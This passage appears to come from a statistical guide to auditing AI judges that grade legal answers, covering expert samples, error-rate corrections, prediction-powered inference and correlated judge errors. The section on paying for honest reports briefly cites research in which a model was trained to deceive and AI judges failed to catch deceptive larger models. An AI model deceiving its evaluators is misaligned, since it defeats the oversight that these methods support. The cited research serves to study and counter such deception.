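Lawyers should also check a random sample of the answers the AI judge settles. Published sample sizes vary widely. *AppellateGen* (2026) had legal experts review 50 cases, while *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) used 200. If the AI judge agrees with lawyers about 90% of the time, the margin of error is about eight percentage points with 50 answers, four with 200 and three with 400.

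As in the audit of an answer key, it is more efficient to sample separately from the answers the judge approved and those it rejected. Suppose the judge approves 850 of 1,000 answers and rejects 150, and lawyers check 200 of the approved answers and 100 of the rejected ones. If 12 of the 200 are wrong, about 51 of the 850 approved answers are probably wrong, though the number could plausibly be from 30 to 87. Even if the lawyers found no errors among the 200, up to about 1.5% of the approved answers could be wrong.

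A sample of about 300 answers is therefore a reasonable minimum for a test of this size, and two lawyers should independently grade about 100 of them to measure how well lawyers agree. The tester should not use these answers to adjust the judge's prompt, and needs a new sample whenever the judge or the type of question changes. When the system under test changes, lawyers should also check some of its new answers, because it may make different mistakes. Checking 300 answers at ten minutes each would take one lawyer 50 hours, but that pace is realistic only if the correct answers are already known.

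## Correcting a score for grader error

Once experts have marked a sample of the answers, the tester can measure how often the AI judge errs and correct the score it gave to the rest. Without a trusted sample, the tester can estimate the graders' accuracy from how often they agree, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for legal questions.

### With a trusted sample

The correction needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the judge passes. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Since a judge passes most right answers and some wrong ones,

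observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) published the numbers needed to try this correction. They collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety law, along with the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o judged each AI answer against the official one. Two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's own answers, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The two researchers' grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

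| | Right, according to people | Wrong, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejected it | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85, and specificity is 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968. The corrected score is therefore

(0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 72%

This has to match the human figure exactly, because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful only for answers that people have not marked. For example, the judge passed 24.5% of GPT-4o's answers when the model had no documents and 59.0% when it had the right ones. If the judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, the true figures were about 26% and 68%, so the documents helped more than the raw scores show. Below a true accuracy of about 18%, this judge's raw scores would be too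 high rather than too low, because it would pass more wrong answers than it would fail right ones.

The correction also treats the human marks on the sample as correct, so when they are wrong, it moves the judge's score towards the mistake. One question in the Korean study was about the first fire inspection of a military building with no recorded approval date. The official answer was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, while the model suggested checking the regulations or asking the fire chief. The judge passed the model's answer and the human graders marked it wrong, but the paper's own commentary describes the advice as procedurally sound.

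### Combining a few expert marks with many AI marks

Correcting the score on new answers adds uncertainty, because both the error rates and the observed pass rate are estimates. Suppose experts mark 200 answers, 144 right and 56 wrong, and find the error rates above. The judge then passes 62.1% of 1,000 other answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. In this example, the interval for the corrected score runs from about 65% to 79%.

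If the 200 answers were a random sample of the same system's work, the tester could have ignored the judge and reported the experts' 72%, with an interval of 66% to 78%. Adding the thousand AI marks made the result slightly less precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this problem is common. Even with unlimited AI marks, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate before the formula can give a more precise result than the expert marks alone. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of chatbot comparisons was good enough, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

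*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same marks. In its simplest form, the tester measures the average gap between the experts and the judge on the sample and adds it to the judge's score on the other answers. The judge was 9.9 points too harsh on the sample, so a score of 60% on new answers becomes 69.9%. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, additional AI marks then reduce the uncertainty without adding bias. A refined version, PPI++, also reduces the judge's influence when its marks are less informative:

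estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on new answers − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the simple version. In the example, the best λ is about 0.58.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 expert marks alone | 6.2 points |
| Correction formula | 6.8 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 5.4 points |
| PPI++ | 4.5 points |

Without the judge, a margin of 4.5 points would take about 380 expert marks, so using the judge has saved almost half of them. It may be hard to save much more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that no correction can save more than half of the expert marks when the judge is no more capable than the system it grades.

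Prediction-powered inference requires a sample that resembles the answers being scored. Suppose the tester reuses the old sample for a new system that is right 50% of the time. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would pass 44.1% of the new system's answers. The correction formula would recover the 50%, but simple prediction-powered inference would give 54% and PPI++ 61%. The formula therefore suits samples whose share of right answers differs from that of the answers being scored, such as a sample to which the tester has added wrong answers. For a random sample of the same system's answers, PPI++ is better.

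### Errors that reverse a ranking

The formula tolerates a different share of right answers, but not different error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
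|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17 to −8 |
| Correction formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49 to −19 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +6 to +24 |

Correcting both models with the same error rates made a wrong ranking look even more certain. This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called *Youden's J*, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. It was 0.82 in the Korean study, but here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ found the right winner but exaggerated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

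A tester comparing legal products should therefore have experts mark some answers from each product and calculate J separately for each. Similar values of J are some evidence that the products can share a correction, but not proof. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their values of J were not clearly different, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

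Judges often make mostly one kind of error. In the Korean study, the judge wrongly rejected twelve times as many answers as it wrongly accepted. It tended to reject right answers when the official answer was short and the model gave more detail. Asked whether an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors, the model listed all the exemptions in the technical standard, while the official answer named one and advised consulting the fire station. The judge rejected the model's answer, but the human graders accepted it.

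Suppose system A writes detailed answers and is right 80% of the time, while system B writes short ones and is right 75% of the time. The judge rejects every wrong answer, but also 20% of A's right answers and 5% of B's. A then scores 64% and B scores 71%, even though A is right more often.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found a reversal of this kind on general-knowledge questions. The paper used the Brier score to rank rules for setting a model's confidence in its answers. Its simplest grader, *exact match*, accepts an answer only if it matches the wording of a reference answer. This grader rejected 48 of 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

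The model gave one right answer a confidence of 100%, and an adjusted rule gave it 72%. Exact match marked the answer wrong, so the Brier scores were 1.00 for the model's estimate and 0.52 for the adjusted rule, which looked better because its confidence was lower. With the correct mark, the scores would have been 0 and 0.08. Over all 141 answers, the adjusted rules scored better by 0.239 points under exact match, but the model's own estimates scored better by 0.103 under human marks. If a system gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjusted rules would have withheld 57 more right answers per 100 and only eight more wrong ones.

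On a fresh set of questions, the human preference was much smaller, at 0.017, and could have been chance. The explanation still holds because it is arithmetic. A grading error affects a comparison in proportion to how differently the two rules treat that answer, and errors in the same direction add up.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose nobody has a trusted sample, but three graders have marked the same answers. Half the answers are right, and each grader is as likely to pass a wrong answer as to reject a right one. If the graders err independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. With a₁ and a₂ for their accuracies,

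agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

It helps to measure how far each grader is above chance, with b = 2a − 1. The equation then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = b₁b₂

If graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%, then

b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only grader 1:

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

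So b₁ = 0.8, b₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. This gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without an answer key. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same calculation to train models on unreliable labels. The equations also have a solution with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the tester must assume that the graders do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It gives each grader separate error rates for right and wrong answers. The software usually starts from the majority's marks, estimates each grader's error rates from them, uses those rates to reweight the votes, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders are enough if they mark two groups of answers with different shares of right ones. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives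 the general rule that R tests (here, graders) require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) groups, which means two groups for two graders and one for three. A legal tester could use a strong system's answers and a weak system's, provided each grader's error rates are the same for both. The biology questions show that AI judges can fall far short of this requirement for equal error rates.

Independence is an even bigger problem. Suppose all three graders make the same mistake on 10% of the answers, perhaps because none of them knows about an obscure provision. The same agreement rates then imply lower accuracies:

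| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared mistakes | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| A shared mistake on 10% of answers | 82% | 68% | 59% |

Both rows fit 74%, 66% and 62% exactly, so the marks can't show which row is true. A tester who assumes independence will overrate all three graders.

AI judges share many errors, which badly violates the assumption of independence. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the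 accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on similar tasks. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with less accurate ones that made different mistakes slightly improved the panel's accuracy.

Disagreement between two graders sets a minimum error rate, and it can also trigger a warning. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes alarms that need no answer key and go off only when the marks prove that at least one judge falls short of a required accuracy. They cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes.

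A tester who only needs to rank systems can make weaker assumptions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that right-or-wrong marks from one judge rank systems correctly, given enough questions, if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system, even if those rates are unknown. This does not hold for scores with three or more levels. Suppose the judge gives system A a score of 1 on 20% of its answers, 2 on 60% and 3 on 20%, and always gives system B a 2. If the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, A's true average is 2.2. If it instead gives a 2 to half of those that deserve a 1, A's true average is 1.8. B's true average is 2.0 in both cases, so the tester cannot tell from the scores alone which system is better.

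### Paying for honest reports

Graders may also report something other than what they believe. A lawyer paid per answer could approve every answer without reading it. *Peer prediction* pays graders according to how well their reports help predict other graders' reports, so it needs no answer key.

In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use for AI models, a separate model first estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after seeing another participant's. The second participant earns

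ln(probability after / probability before)

Suppose the predictor gives a 40% chance that grader 2 will say West Virginia may deduct overpaid food stamps. Given grader 1's report, it raises this to 60%. If grader 2 does say this, grader 1 scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. A report chosen at random doesn't change the prediction, so it scores 0.

If all participants start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher expected reward. Real graders have different beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove that the result still approximately holds if there are enough participants and predictors drawn from the same varied population. In their experiments, they trained a model to deceive, then restored most of its lost truthfulness with the help of a predictor with 135 million parameters,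 one-sixtieth of the model's size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when they evaluated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

These results concern deliberate deception, but a grader who has never heard of West Virginia's provision is honestly mistaken. If every grader shares that mistake, their honest reports will predict one another well and earn good payments. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a related scheme that can sometimes reward a minority that knows better, though it still requires somebody to have found the provision. Each grader also predicts how the others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted earn more. If graders expect 10% to say the provision exists and 30% do, that answer earns ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10, while the majority's earns ln(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25.

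### Reporting a range

A corrected score depends on its assumptions, so the tester should show how much it changes when they do. For a judge that passed 62.1% of the answers, the true rate could be any of these:

| | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 0.90 | 74% | 69% | 65% |
| Specificity 0.968 | 77% | 72% | 68% |

Fiedler recommends publishing the raw score, the correction method, the size and source of the expert sample, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, all with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs between systems, the tester should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favorable result.

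Without a trusted sample, the tester can vary the assumed share of common mistakes, as in the table for the three graders. Vossler and colleagues similarly vary their assumptions about the judges' quality to see how rankings change. The rankings barely changed on some benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions. They did change on a set of hard mathematics problems, so a single ranking would have been misleading for that set.

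For the example with 200 expert marks, a suitable report might read: "The AI judge passed 62% of 1,000 answers. If its error rates were the same as on the 200 answers our experts marked, the system's accuracy is between 65% and 79%. If the experts also wrongly approved up to one in 20 of the answers they passed, accuracy could be as low as 62%."
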